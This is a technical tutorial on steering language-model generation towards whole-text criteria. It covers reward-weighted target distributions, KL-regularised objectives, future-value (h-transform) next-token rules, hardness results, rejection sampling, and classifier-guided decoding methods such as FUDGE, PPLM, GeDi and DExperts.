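# Imposing whole-text criteria on language-model generation with classifiers, hard rules and learned rewards

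## What does it mean to put a condition on a whole text?

Controlled text generation means steering a language model towards text with a chosen property. The text might need to be polite, be valid computer code, have a particular sentence structure, or give an answer that people would prefer to the alternatives. A language model produces text in small pieces and at each step gives probabilities for the next piece only, but the property usually belongs to the finished text. For example, the last word of a reply can make it rude, and one missing bracket can stop a program from compiling.

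The obvious approach is to put an instruction in the prompt. This often works, but it isn't guaranteed to, and it provides no way to set how strongly the property should count. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4, already an old model by then, the grammatical skeleton of a sentence to fill with words. It returned "There is clearly a big problem", which contains an adjective that the skeleton had no slot for.

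The alternative is to express the property as a numerical weight on each finished text, multiply the model's probability of that text by the weight, and treat the result as the target distribution.

### From tokens to whole texts

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. Given the part of a text written so far, the prefix, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a special end-of-text token. Multiplying these probabilities along a text y of T tokens gives the probability of the whole:

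p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1}) × p(end | y)

The bar means "given". The factorisation is exact because it is the chain rule of probability. It makes the base model, p, a distribution over finished texts, provided that generation eventually stops with probability 1. A model that violates this condition assigns some probability to texts that never end, as Aboulalaâ notes, though the usual families of models satisfy it. Any prompt is a further condition on every factor, but the formulas below omit it for readability.

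To generate a text, a program draws the first token at random according to the tokens' probabilities, appends it, computes the probabilities for the next token, and repeats until it draws the end token. Aboulalaâ compares each draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. Because the draws follow the factorisation, the finished text is an exact sample from p(y), even though the program chooses only one token at a time and never lists the possible texts.

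Deployed systems usually adjust the sampling slightly. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities, and truncation schemes (top-k, top-p) discard improbable tokens before sampling. None of these settings contains any information about politeness or grammar. When they are used, p can stand for the adjusted model, and everything below still holds.

The running example is a toy model with two tokens, A and B, in which every text is exactly two tokens long. The first token is A or B with probability 0.5 each. After an A, the next token is A with probability 0.9; after a B, A and B are equally likely. So p(AA) = 0.45, p(AB) = 0.05, and p(BA) = p(BB) = 0.25.

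### The target distribution

A criterion c is a function that gives every finished text a weight of zero or more. The target distribution q* is the base model reweighted by it:

q*(y) = p(y) c(y) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) c(y)

The sum runs over all texts, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) use this form in their survey of generation methods, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, to cover work on style, toxicity, correctness and human preference. Terms vary, but many papers call p the prior, c a potential and q* the posterior. Two that do so for quite different purposes are *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) and *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), which uses the criterion to keep the risk of bad outputs below a chosen level.

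Z, the normalising constant, is the average weight of a text drawn from the base model. A text is therefore more probable under q* than under the base model only if its weight is above that average. Even a text with a fairly high weight can still become less probable if the average is higher.

If two texts have the same weight, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under q* as under the base model. For example, Xefteri and colleagues' system filled the skeleton mentioned above with "There is always a chance" and "There is never a reason". Both received a weight of 0.99 for matching the structure, and the base model made the first about 3.4 times as probable as the second, so the same ratio holds under q*. The main attraction of this definition is that it adds the criterion and otherwise preserves the base model's preferences, including its preference for fluent language. However, if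 p gives a text zero probability, so does q*, whatever the text's weight.

p(y)c(y) is easy to compute for any single text, by running the model and the criterion on the text and multiplying the results. Z is much harder to compute because it is a sum over all possible texts, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of twenty tokens alone. Xefteri and colleagues describe both computing Z exactly and sampling exactly from the target as generally intractable.

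### Classifiers, hard rules and rewards

Suppose a classifier estimates p(a | y), the probability that text y has attribute a, such as positive sentiment. The criterion is then c(y) = p(a | y)^λ, where the exponent λ sets how much the classifier counts. At λ = 0 the classifier has no influence. At λ = 1 the target is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for base-model texts with the attribute, and Z is the probability that a base-model text has it. This holds only as far as the classifier's probabilities are right, and the classifier is usually a trained network that makes errors. Larger values of λ exaggerate the classifier's distinctions beyond what Bayes' rule warrants, which people often want in practice. Welleck and colleagues write this exponent as β, but we use λ because they also use β for the reward penalty below, where a larger value has the opposite effect.

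A hard rule is a yes-or-no criterion: c(y) = 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for all others. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but is otherwise free to behave as before. Texts that break the rule drop to probability zero, the rest scale up by the common factor 1/Z, and Z is the share of base-model texts that pass. (Readers who look up the formula should beware: both Welleck and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues print the two values the wrong way round, though the surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear.)

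When the criterion comes from a reward r(y), which may be negative and has no natural upper limit, the weight is c(y) = exp(r(y)/β), with β > 0. The reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of responses. A reward of 0 does not exclude a text, since exp(0) = 1. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies every weight and Z by the same factor, so rewards affect the probabilities only through their differences, measured in units of β.

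Here are all three applied to the toy model. The rule is "ends in B", and the classifier scores and rewards are made up.

| Text | p | Passes rule | q* under rule | Classifier score | q* with λ = 1 | Reward | q* with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.45 | no | 0 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.17 |
| AB | 0.05 | yes | 1/6 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| BA | 0.25 | no | 0 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.09 |
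| BB | 0.25 | yes | 5/6 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Z | | | 0.30 | | 0.385 | | 2.68 |

Under the rule, AB and BB share all the probability in the ratio 1 to 5, the same ratio as in the base model. In the classifier column, AA stays slightly ahead of AB, even though AB scores 0.8 and AA only 0.1, because the base model made AA nine times as probable. Raising λ to 2 lowers AA to 0.02 and raises AB to 0.12. In the reward column, AB's probability hardly changes, even though its reward is higher than that of AA and BA, because its weight of e, about 2.72, is close to the average weight of 2.68.

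The classifier form is a special case of the reward form, because the two weights are identical when the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and β = 1/λ.

### Where the exponential comes from

The exponential is the solution to an optimisation problem. Suppose the aim is a distribution q over texts with a high average reward. Taken alone, this aim has an unwelcome solution: put all the probability on the single text with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they argue that it would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The standard remedy is to charge q for moving away from the base model. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

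KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

which is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise. With a price of β on each unit of divergence, the objective becomes

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖p)

Both terms are averages over q, so they combine into one sum:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / [ p(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets is the base probability times the weight, which by the definition of the target equals Z q*(y). The probabilities q(y) add up to 1, so Z comes out of the sum as a constant:

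J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖q*)

Only the last term depends on q. It is never positive, and it is zero only when q = q*, so the target is the unique optimum and the best attainable value is β log Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar proof, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's entire course of action instead of a text. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, instead adds a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, sets the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero, and solves. The solution is the same: log(q(y)/p(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant. Both methods need rewards with an upper bound, so that Z is finite.

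We can check this with the toy model, using the rewards in the table and β = 1. The base model has an average reward of 0.55 and no penalty, so J = 0.55. A system that always outputs BB gets the full reward of 2 but has a penalty of log 4, about 1.39, so J = 0.61. The target has an average reward of 1.43 and a penalty of 0.44, so J = 0.99.

Fan points out that the formula applies regardless of where the reward comes from, be it human preferences or an automatic correctness check. He also warns that common training algorithms optimise approximations of J, so a model trained with them may not reach q*.

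### What β does

For any two texts y and y′, the target's odds are the base model's odds times exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β). When β is large, that factor is close to 1. At β = 10, the toy target's probabilities for AA, AB, BA and BB are 0.42, 0.05, 0.24 and 0.29, nearly the same as the base model's. At β = 0.5, the probability of BB is 93%. As β approaches zero, so does the probability of every text except those with the highest reward. If several texts tie for the highest reward, the probability is split among them in the base model's proportions.

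A hard rule can be expressed as a reward of 1 for texts that pass and 0 for texts that fail. Dymetman shows that with this reward, as β goes to zero, the target converges to the hard-rule target, which is the base model restricted to acceptable texts. For every positive β, however, some probability remains on texts that fail. With "ends in B" as the rule, texts drawn from the toy model's target pass 54% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.2.

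Dymetman also gives a reason to want the hard-rule target, q*. Among the infinitely many distributions that never break the rule, q* has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. Average reward alone is not enough to identify it. A system that always outputs AB obeys "ends in B" without exception, so it has the same average reward as a better system, although the base model gave AB a probability of only 0.05. The KL divergence of q* from the base model is log(1/Z), about 1.2 in the example, so any system that always obeys a rule the base model rarely satisfies must differ greatly from the base model.

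### Sampling from the target or searching for the best text

Sampling from q* should produce each text y with frequency q*(y) over many runs. Searching means looking for the one text that is best by some measure and returning it every time. Which text is best depends on the measure. For example, at β = 10 the most probable text under the toy target is still AA, while the text with the highest reward is BB.

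There is a decent case for searching. Someone who needs a document translated generally wants one translation, and Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarisation one might care only about the single best output. Aboulalaâ rates beam search, which keeps and extends a handful of the most probable prefixes at each step, as excellent for such tasks, where the input largely determines the output. If the criterion is a hard rule with a reliable checker, say for answers to a mathematics problem, a user may be content with any text that passes. The two aims then hardly conflict, since every sample from q* has the top score.

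The most probable text can be very odd. Welleck and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, even though that is very unlikely to occur and a typical sequence is a nearly even mix of heads and tails. Something similar happens in language models. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) compared beam-search translations with random samples from the same models. In its low-resource setting, on text from a new domain, the beam-search output appeared among 1,000 samples for fewer than one input in ten. Exact search can do even worse and return an empty text. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) found that the problem remained in larger models. The most probable outputs of Meta's LLaMA models were often empty, especially for open-ended prompts. When an instruction-tuned model's most probable output was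 not empty, it was usually good.

This evidence counts against searching p, and less clearly against searching q*. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) searched for the most probable text that met a condition, such as a given length, which is the same as searching for the most probable text under a hard-rule target. With translation and story models, the text it found was nearly always sensible, provided the required length was not too short. Sampling has a different weakness, which truncation is meant to address. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, as in Aboulalaâ's example, a 500-token sample is almost certain to contain at least one, and the rest of the text then builds on it.

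Sampling is useful because a distribution contains more than a single text does. Repeated samples can be used to measure the model's uncertainty, and Korbak and colleagues add that comparing or pooling many samples often beats the single most probable output in translation and question answering. Open-ended writing also needs variety for its own sake. If the score is learned, always choosing the highest-scoring text means relying on the score where an error would do the most damage.

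Sampling from q* does not guarantee variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings, such as a small penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers, tend to specify targets whose probability is already concentrated. By the odds formula, a reward advantage of 0.1 at β = 0.01 multiplies a text's odds by about 22,000. With equal rewards the factor is 1, so a correct answer that the base model rarely gives remains rare. A narrow output can therefore be a faithful sample from a narrow target, in which case the remedy would be to change the criterion or β.

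Korbak and colleagues recommend separating the task of specifying the target from the task of sampling from it. The formula for q* only specifies the target. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) attributes the difficulty of sampling to the mismatch between a base model that generates from left to right and a target that depends on the score of the full text. Drawing the next token correctly would require knowing the criterion's average value over all the ways the base model might finish the text.

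## Why is it not enough to check the criterion at every token?

A check on an unfinished text can show that the criterion is still satisfiable, but the target distribution q* depends on how likely the base model is to go on and satisfy it. In the toy model with the rule "ends in B", a B can still follow a first token of either A or B, so the check passes both and leaves each with its base probability of 0.5. Yet five in six texts from the target distribution start with B, because the base model writes a final B half the time after a B and only one time in ten after an A. Filtering the next tokens with such a check, called masking, therefore guarantees that the text obeys the rule but not that it comes from q*.

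### The future value of a prefix

The missing quantity is the future value of a prefix, the average of the criterion over the ways the base model would complete it:

V(prefix) = Σ p(rest | prefix) c(prefix + rest)

The sum is over every possible completion of the text. For a hard rule, V is the probability that the text will pass if the base model finishes it. The future value of the empty prefix is Z, and the future value of a finished text is its weight c(y).

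The correct next-token probabilities follow in two steps. Write q*(prefix) for the probability that a text drawn from the target begins with a given prefix. It is the sum of the target probabilities of all such texts:

q*(prefix) = Σ p(prefix) p(rest | prefix) c(prefix + rest) / Z = p(prefix) V(prefix) / Z

The same formula holds for the prefix with one more token on the end. Dividing the longer version by the shorter one cancels Z and leaves

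q*(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token) / V(prefix)

So a token's probability rises above its base value if the token raises the future value, and falls below it if the token lowers the future value. The probabilities add up to 1 because V(prefix) is the average of V(prefix + token) over the base model's next token. Multiplying the probabilities over a whole text cancels the intermediate V terms and leaves p(y)c(y)/Z. Drawing one token at a time by this rule therefore produces exact samples from q*, just as ordinary generation produces exact samples from p.

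In probability theory, the rule is called Doob's h-transform, a general way of conditioning a random process on a later event. It multiplies the probability of each step by a function h of the state the step leads to, and here h is V. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) applies it to texts that must fit a grammar and calls V the survival probability. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) does the same but calls V future validity.

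For the three criteria applied to the toy model earlier, the values are:

| Criterion | V(A) | V(B) | Z | Probability that the first token is A under q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule "ends in B" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1/6 |
| Classifier, λ = 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.385 | 0.22 |
| Reward, β = 1 | 1.17 | 4.19 | 2.68 | 0.22 |

Under the rule, the first token should be A with probability 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/6. If it is A, the second token must be B, since 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1. This gives AB a probability of 1/6 and BB the remaining 5/6, as in the original table.

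In the reward row, V is the average of the weights exp(r/β), not of the rewards. After a first token of B, the average reward is 1, which would give a weight of 2.72, but V(B) is 4.19 because the exponential gives high rewards more influence on the average. A program that mistakenly exponentiated the average reward would start with A 29% of the time instead of 22%.

### Why V is hard to compute

V is easy to compute in a model with two-token texts. For longer texts, V, like Z, is a sum with exponentially many terms. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text ends in the word "love", which is close to "ends in B".

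A sum with a huge number of terms can still have a shortcut. Suppose the toy model wrote texts of 1,000 tokens, always choosing the next token by looking only at the last one. With one token to go, the future values after A and B are 0.1 and 0.5. With two to go they are 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30, and with three to go 0.156 and 0.22. Each pair follows from the one before, so about a thousand such steps replace a sum over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts. The shortcut works because all prefixes of the same length that end in A have the same future. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, explain that it extends to any model with a bounded memory, as long as a machine with a bounded memory can also check the rule. A language model's next token can depend on the entire prefix, however, so two prefixes that differ in one early word may need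 separate calculations. (Conditions on the beginning of a text are always easy. The program starts from the required words, as it does with a prompt.)

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* attributes the difficulty to a lack of structure in the base model and a lack of structure in the criterion, and either lack alone is enough to cause it.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the knapsack problem as the criterion. Each token is 0 or 1 and marks whether an item of known weight is packed, and the packed items must weigh exactly a given total. The base model can be as simple as a series of coin flips. Checking a finished text only requires adding up the weights, but finding a text that passes is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it (one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's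 size) would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Almost all computer scientists assume that no such method exists (P ≠ NP). A program that could compute V, or even just whether V is above zero, could pack the knapsack correctly one item at a time, so V must be hard to compute too.

For some rules, finding one acceptable text is easy but computing V is hard, because V requires the total probability of all acceptable texts. Nie and colleagues prove that computing V exactly is #P-hard for context-free grammars, which describe the nested syntax of programming languages, even when the base model ignores context. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

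Pachet and Roy put the difficulty in the base model instead and use a very simple rule, that the text must have a given length. Their model writes m random bits, which set the m variables of a logical formula to true or false. If these settings make the formula true, the model ends the text immediately. Otherwise, it writes one more token first. Every next-token probability is quick to compute, but the share of texts that end at the earlier point equals the number of settings that make the formula true, divided by 2^m. Computing this share exactly would therefore give the number of solutions to the formula, and counting those is also #P-hard.

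Botta and colleagues have another result that requires no assumption about P and NP, but assumes that a method can only query the base model for next tokens and can't inspect its workings. Their model writes H − 1 random bits and then a last bit that makes the number of ones odd, except after one secret string of bits, when it makes the number even. The rule asks for an even number, so the model can produce only one text that passes. Querying any other string of H − 1 bits shows only that it is not the secret one, so finding the secret takes on the order of 2^(H−1) queries on average, or hundreds of billions for 40 tokens. With V, a method could find the secret bit by bit, because V drops to zero as soon as a prefix departs from it. Botta and colleagues think such an obstacle is plausible in practice because language models behave unpredictably on long, improbable texts, though a good answer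 is unlikely to be this hard to find in a real model.

### Could a model learn the right probabilities?

If training could produce a new left-to-right model with the next-token probabilities of q*, V would be built into the model's parameters and nobody would have to compute it separately.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a simple case in which this fails. In its example, each text states the product of two large random primes and then lists the primes. An ordinary program can generate such texts easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to write the product first and then, in effect, factor it to finish the text. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, the distribution of any ordinary language model's output differs almost entirely from the intended one once the numbers are long enough.

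*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that there are distributions for which scoring a whole text is quick but the next-token probabilities are NP-hard to compute or even approximate. The proof needs a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that NP-hard problems remain hard even for an algorithm given a hint of moderate size for each input length, no matter how much effort went into preparing the hint. A model's parameters are such a hint, so more training data and computation don't help. A fast model would need a number of parameters that grows faster than any power of the text's length. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) restates this as a choice between impractical running time and impractical memory.

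*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a theorem about targets with a hard rule. If P ≠ NP, there is a fast base model and a fast yes-or-no check for which no fast left-to-right model can produce all the texts in the target and no others, so none can match the target's probabilities either.

These limits apply to models that can both generate a text and compute its probability quickly. Lin and colleagues show that a model can avoid the limits by giving up either ability. An energy-based model, which only scores whole texts, cannot generate them quickly. A model that writes hidden tokens before the visible text cannot quickly compute the visible text's probability, which is a sum over all possible hidden drafts. The hidden draft helps in the primes example because a model that could write the primes there would only have to multiply them.

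These results probably shouldn't worry someone who wants polite replies very much, because they describe the worst case and rely on deliberately awkward constructions. They rule out a fast method that works for every model and every criterion, but they don't settle whether a given criterion is hard for a given model. Pachet and Roy connect their theorem with the way language models miss a required syllable count by one. Such misses are consistent with the theorem, but they could also happen because the model is bad at counting syllables. The #P-hardness results also concern only exact values, and Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, note that in some settings an approximate V is tractable when the exact one isn't.

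### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is exact and does not need V. It draws a complete text y from the base model and keeps it with probability c(y)/M, where M is the largest weight any text can have. Otherwise, it discards the text and tries again. The probability that a single draw produces y and keeps it is p(y)c(y)/M. Summing this over all texts gives Z/M, the probability that a draw is kept. Dividing the first probability by the second gives p(y)c(y)/Z, so the kept texts are exact samples from q*.

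The average number of draws is M/Z. For a hard rule, M is 1, and the program generates until a text passes, which takes an average of 1/Z draws. In the toy model, the average is 3.3 draws for "ends in B", 0.9/0.385 or about 2.3 with the classifier, and e²/2.68 or about 2.8 with the reward. If M/Z is unknown, the program needs a safe upper limit for it. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a version that takes such a limit, estimates Z from an initial batch of draws, and samples from q* with a small error that shrinks quickly as the number of draws grows.

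The number of draws rejection sampling needs depends on how often the base model satisfies the criterion unaided. In one experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues had a small model complete strings of brackets, and chose prompts on which it succeeded between 1% and 10% of the time. Rejection sampling therefore needed about 10 to 100 draws per accepted text, few enough for them to use it as the reference for measuring other methods. Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, on strings of 16 brackets that had to balance and nest no more than three deep. Its probability of producing a valid string was about 10⁻⁷, so rejection sampling would need about ten million draws for each one.

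Longer texts are less likely to pass if every token is another chance to break the rule. Suppose a model chooses among three equally likely tokens, one of which is forbidden. A text of H tokens passes with probability (2/3)^H, so getting an acceptable text takes on average about 58 draws at 10 tokens and about 640 million at 50. Much of this work is wasted, because the program finishes texts that broke the rule at the start.

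### How much a perfect V would save

With a perfect V, a program can reject single tokens instead of whole texts. It proposes a token from the base model, accepts it with probability proportional to V(prefix + token), and moves on to the next position after an acceptance. Rohatgi and colleagues compare the costs of the two approaches with two coverage coefficients:

- The sequence-level coefficient is the largest value of q*(y)/p(y) for any text. It equals M/Z, the average number of complete texts that rejection sampling draws.
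- The action-level coefficient is the largest value of q*(token | prefix)/p(token | prefix) for any token after any prefix. It limits the average number of proposals per token, so a text of H tokens takes at most about H times this many.

The sequence-level coefficient can be far larger than the action-level coefficient, as in an example from Botta and colleagues. The base model writes H random bits, and the only acceptable text is all zeros. The target gives this text a probability of 1 and the base model gives it 2^(−H), so the sequence-level coefficient is 2^H. At each position, the target gives a zero a probability of 1 and the base model gives it 0.5, so the action-level coefficient is 2. When H is 20, rejecting whole texts takes an average of about 21 million token draws, compared with 40 when rejecting single tokens.

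The gap arises because the ratio for a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of twenty tokens has a ratio of 2, the ratios multiply to about a million when a program has to get every token right in one attempt, but they sum to only 40 when it can settle each token before going on.

For shorter texts, the action-level coefficient can be larger than the sequence-level one. In the toy model under "ends in B", the sequence-level coefficient is 3.3. The action-level coefficient is 10, because the target always follows an A with a B and the base model does so one time in ten. The 10 is a worst case that only one text in six reaches. On average, token-level rejection still draws fewer tokens per finished text than whole-text rejection, 5 compared with 6.7.

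Without V, no general method can do much better than rejection sampling. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for methods that can only draw texts from the base model and score them. In their construction, all texts are equally likely under the base model. A secret set containing a fraction 10/C of the texts has weight C, and the rest have weight 1. The target puts about 90% of its probability on the secret set. But a method that scores fewer than C/40 texts will probably see none of the set, and then it can't distinguish this criterion from one that gives every text the same weight. The number of scores it needs is therefore proportional to C, which is also the limit on the sequence-level coefficient.

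A faster method must use information from unfinished texts or from known structure in the criterion. The direct way to estimate V for a prefix is to sample many completions from the base model and average their weights. But when one completion in ten million passes, telling a good next token from a bad one takes tens of millions of completions, so the usual alternative is to train a network to predict V from the prefix.

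## How can a classifier steer each next token?

To learn the future value V, a network needs prefixes with known outcomes, and any collection of labelled, finished texts contains many of them. *FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation; Yang and Klein, 2021) takes every prefix of each text and gives it the finished text's label. A formal text of thirty tokens thus becomes thirty training examples labelled "formal", ranging from the first token alone to the full text.

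One such label is weak evidence about a short prefix, because formal and informal texts can begin with the same word. Over many examples, the predictor does best if its output for a prefix is the share of texts with that prefix that are formal. When the training texts are samples from the base model, this share is V. In the toy model under "ends in B", the predictor would then learn the correct values of 0.1 after an A and 0.5 after a B.

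During generation, the program multiplies each token's base probability by the predicted probability of the attribute a:

q(token | prefix) ∝ p(token | prefix) × P(a | prefix + token)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the program divides the products by their total to make them add up to 1. The formula is the exact next-token rule with a prediction in place of V(prefix + token). The program must run the predictor on every candidate token, so Yang and Klein kept the predictor small and considered only the 200 most likely tokens under the base model. They warn that FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute, both because of this cut-off and because the predictor is only approximate.

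### A test on Shakespeare's couplets

Yang and Klein's cleanest test used poetry, because a simple program could check the results. They gave the base model, GPT2-Medium (a small OpenAI model from 2019), the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, and it had to write the second. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, with every second one stressed), rhyme with the first line, and end a sentence. The predictors learned from 10 million samples of GPT2-Medium's ordinary output, which contained almost no correct couplets.

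| Method | Share of lines that passed | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

Fine-tuning means training the base model further, here on examples marked with their metre and rhyme. PPLM steers the model's internal state. The grammaticality figure is the average probability that a separate classifier gives to a line being grammatical. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower values usually mean more fluent text.

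FUDGE succeeded twice as often as fine-tuning at the same level of grammaticality. Grammaticality fell from 0.52 with the base model to 0.44 with FUDGE, but this doesn't show that FUDGE missed its target distribution. The base model failed on all 154 lines, so acceptable lines must be rare in its output, and even exact samples from the target distribution might be less grammatical than the base model's usual text. FUDGE's tie with Shakespeare means little, as Yang and Klein acknowledge, because their checker rejects his archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes, and the two quality measures are suited to modern English.

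One successful line shows how predicting the future helps. To rhyme with "fear", FUDGE generated "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." The word "clear" could have come right after "That's", the seventh syllable, but the rhyme would have been too early. Adding "pretty" moved it to the tenth syllable.

A second experiment, on topics such as space and politics, included a method without such foresight that only raised the probability of every word on a list for the topic. It often degenerated into repeating the list. Human raters gave its fluency 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for FUDGE.

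The predictor's training texts don't always come from the base model. To make Spanish–English translations more formal, Yang and Klein trained it on a separate collection of formal and informal English. Its output then describes how texts in that collection tend to turn out, which is not quite V for the translation model. The average formality score rose modestly, from 0.45 to 0.51, and BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 17.0 to 18.0. Rewriting the finished translations with a style-transfer model raised formality to 0.96 but more than halved BLEU, because it lost much of the meaning.

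### Changing the model's activations

PPLM is older than FUDGE and works inside the base model. A language model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed and uses them to predict the next one. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, adjusted these stored activations, H, so that a small classifier reading them would find the attribute more likely. The adjustment ΔH starts at zero, and the program updates it several times before each token:

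ΔH ← ΔH + η g / ‖g‖^γ, where g is the gradient of log P(a | H + ΔH)

The gradient is the direction in which the classifier's log-probability rises fastest. The step size is η, and γ sets how strongly the program rescales the gradient by its length. Three to ten updates per token worked in practice. The model then computes its next-token probabilities from H + ΔH.

Without restraint, the updates soon produce unrealistic text that still scores well with the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty for moving away from the original next-token probabilities. They also sampled from a weighted geometric mean of the changed and unchanged probabilities, with 80 to 95% of the weight on the changed ones.

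This procedure is only loosely related to sampling from q*. Yang and Klein point out that it optimises the attribute for the text's immediate extension, not for the finished text. It is also slow, since every update needs a backward pass through the model. PPLM's score of zero on the couplets is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because Yang and Klein found that its metre and rhyme predictors were very poor. The layer they read probably doesn't contain this information in an accessible form. In the topic experiment, where the classifier's task was easier, raters found 45% of PPLM's texts on topic, compared with 74% of FUDGE's.

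### Classifying with language models

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a cheap way to classify every possible next token at once. They trained a small language model on labelled texts, with a code at the start of each text for its label. The model can then compute how probable a prefix is among texts with the attribute and among texts without it, and Bayes' rule turns the two figures into a classification:

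P(a | prefix) = P(a) P(prefix | a) / [ P(a) P(prefix | a) + P(not a) P(prefix | not a) ]

A language model gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary in one pass, so two passes, one per label, are enough to classify every candidate token. Guiding GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, this way took 0.095 seconds per token. The model alone took 0.060 seconds, and PPLM took 3.1 seconds.

Comparing the two labels also cancels out whatever they have in common. Krause and colleagues trained a sentiment guide on film reviews and used it to produce positive continuations of book chapters. Annotators thought 61% of the continuations resembled film reviews when the guide generated them itself, but only 2% when it steered GPT2-XL. The steered text was still more positive than what GPT2-XL generated unsteered.

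Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used the ratio of two models directly. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on comments with the desired attribute (the expert, p₊) and another on comments with the opposite attribute (the anti-expert, p₋). The next-token rule is

q(token | prefix) ∝ p(token | prefix) × [ p₊(token | prefix) / p₋(token | prefix) ]^α

The exponent α sets the strength of the steering and was 2 for reducing toxicity. The program truncates the base model's next-token probabilities before applying the ratio.

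By Bayes' rule, if both models were perfect, the ratio would equal the factor by which a token changes the odds of the attribute. The exact rule instead uses the factor by which the token changes the attribute's probability. The two factors are nearly the same for a rare attribute but very different for a common one. A token that raises the chance of a polite text from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the probability by 1.1 but the odds by 11. DExperts therefore steers more strongly than Bayes' rule even at α = 1. In the toy model under "ends in B", it would start with A 10% of the time instead of 17%.

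Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 harmless prompts (1,000 for PPLM, because it needs more computation). They drew 25 continuations for each prompt and scored them with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. It rated at least one continuation toxic for 52% of prompts with plain GPT-2 and almost as many with PPLM, but for only 22% with GeDi and 13% with DExperts. GeDi raised perplexity from 25 to 60, while DExperts raised it only to 32. Human raters also judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 and equally fluent.

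DExperts needs little training data. With about 650 toxic comments for the anti-expert and a similar amount of text for the expert, it reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did. It also worked on a version of GPT-3 that outsiders could use only through an interface showing the 100 most likely tokens.

### Estimating the future value without training a predictor

A more recent method, SConE, needs no labelled texts beyond those that trained the original classifier. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* describes how it estimates V from the finished-text classifier alone. At each step the program takes the ten likeliest next tokens and, for each one, quickly drafts a possible continuation with the help of a small auxiliary model. It runs the classifier on the draft s and computes the gradient of the score, ∇c(s), which shows how the score would respond to small changes in the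 words. Then it estimates the average score over similar texts:

V ≈ c(s) + ∇c(s) · (average embedding of similar texts − embedding of s)

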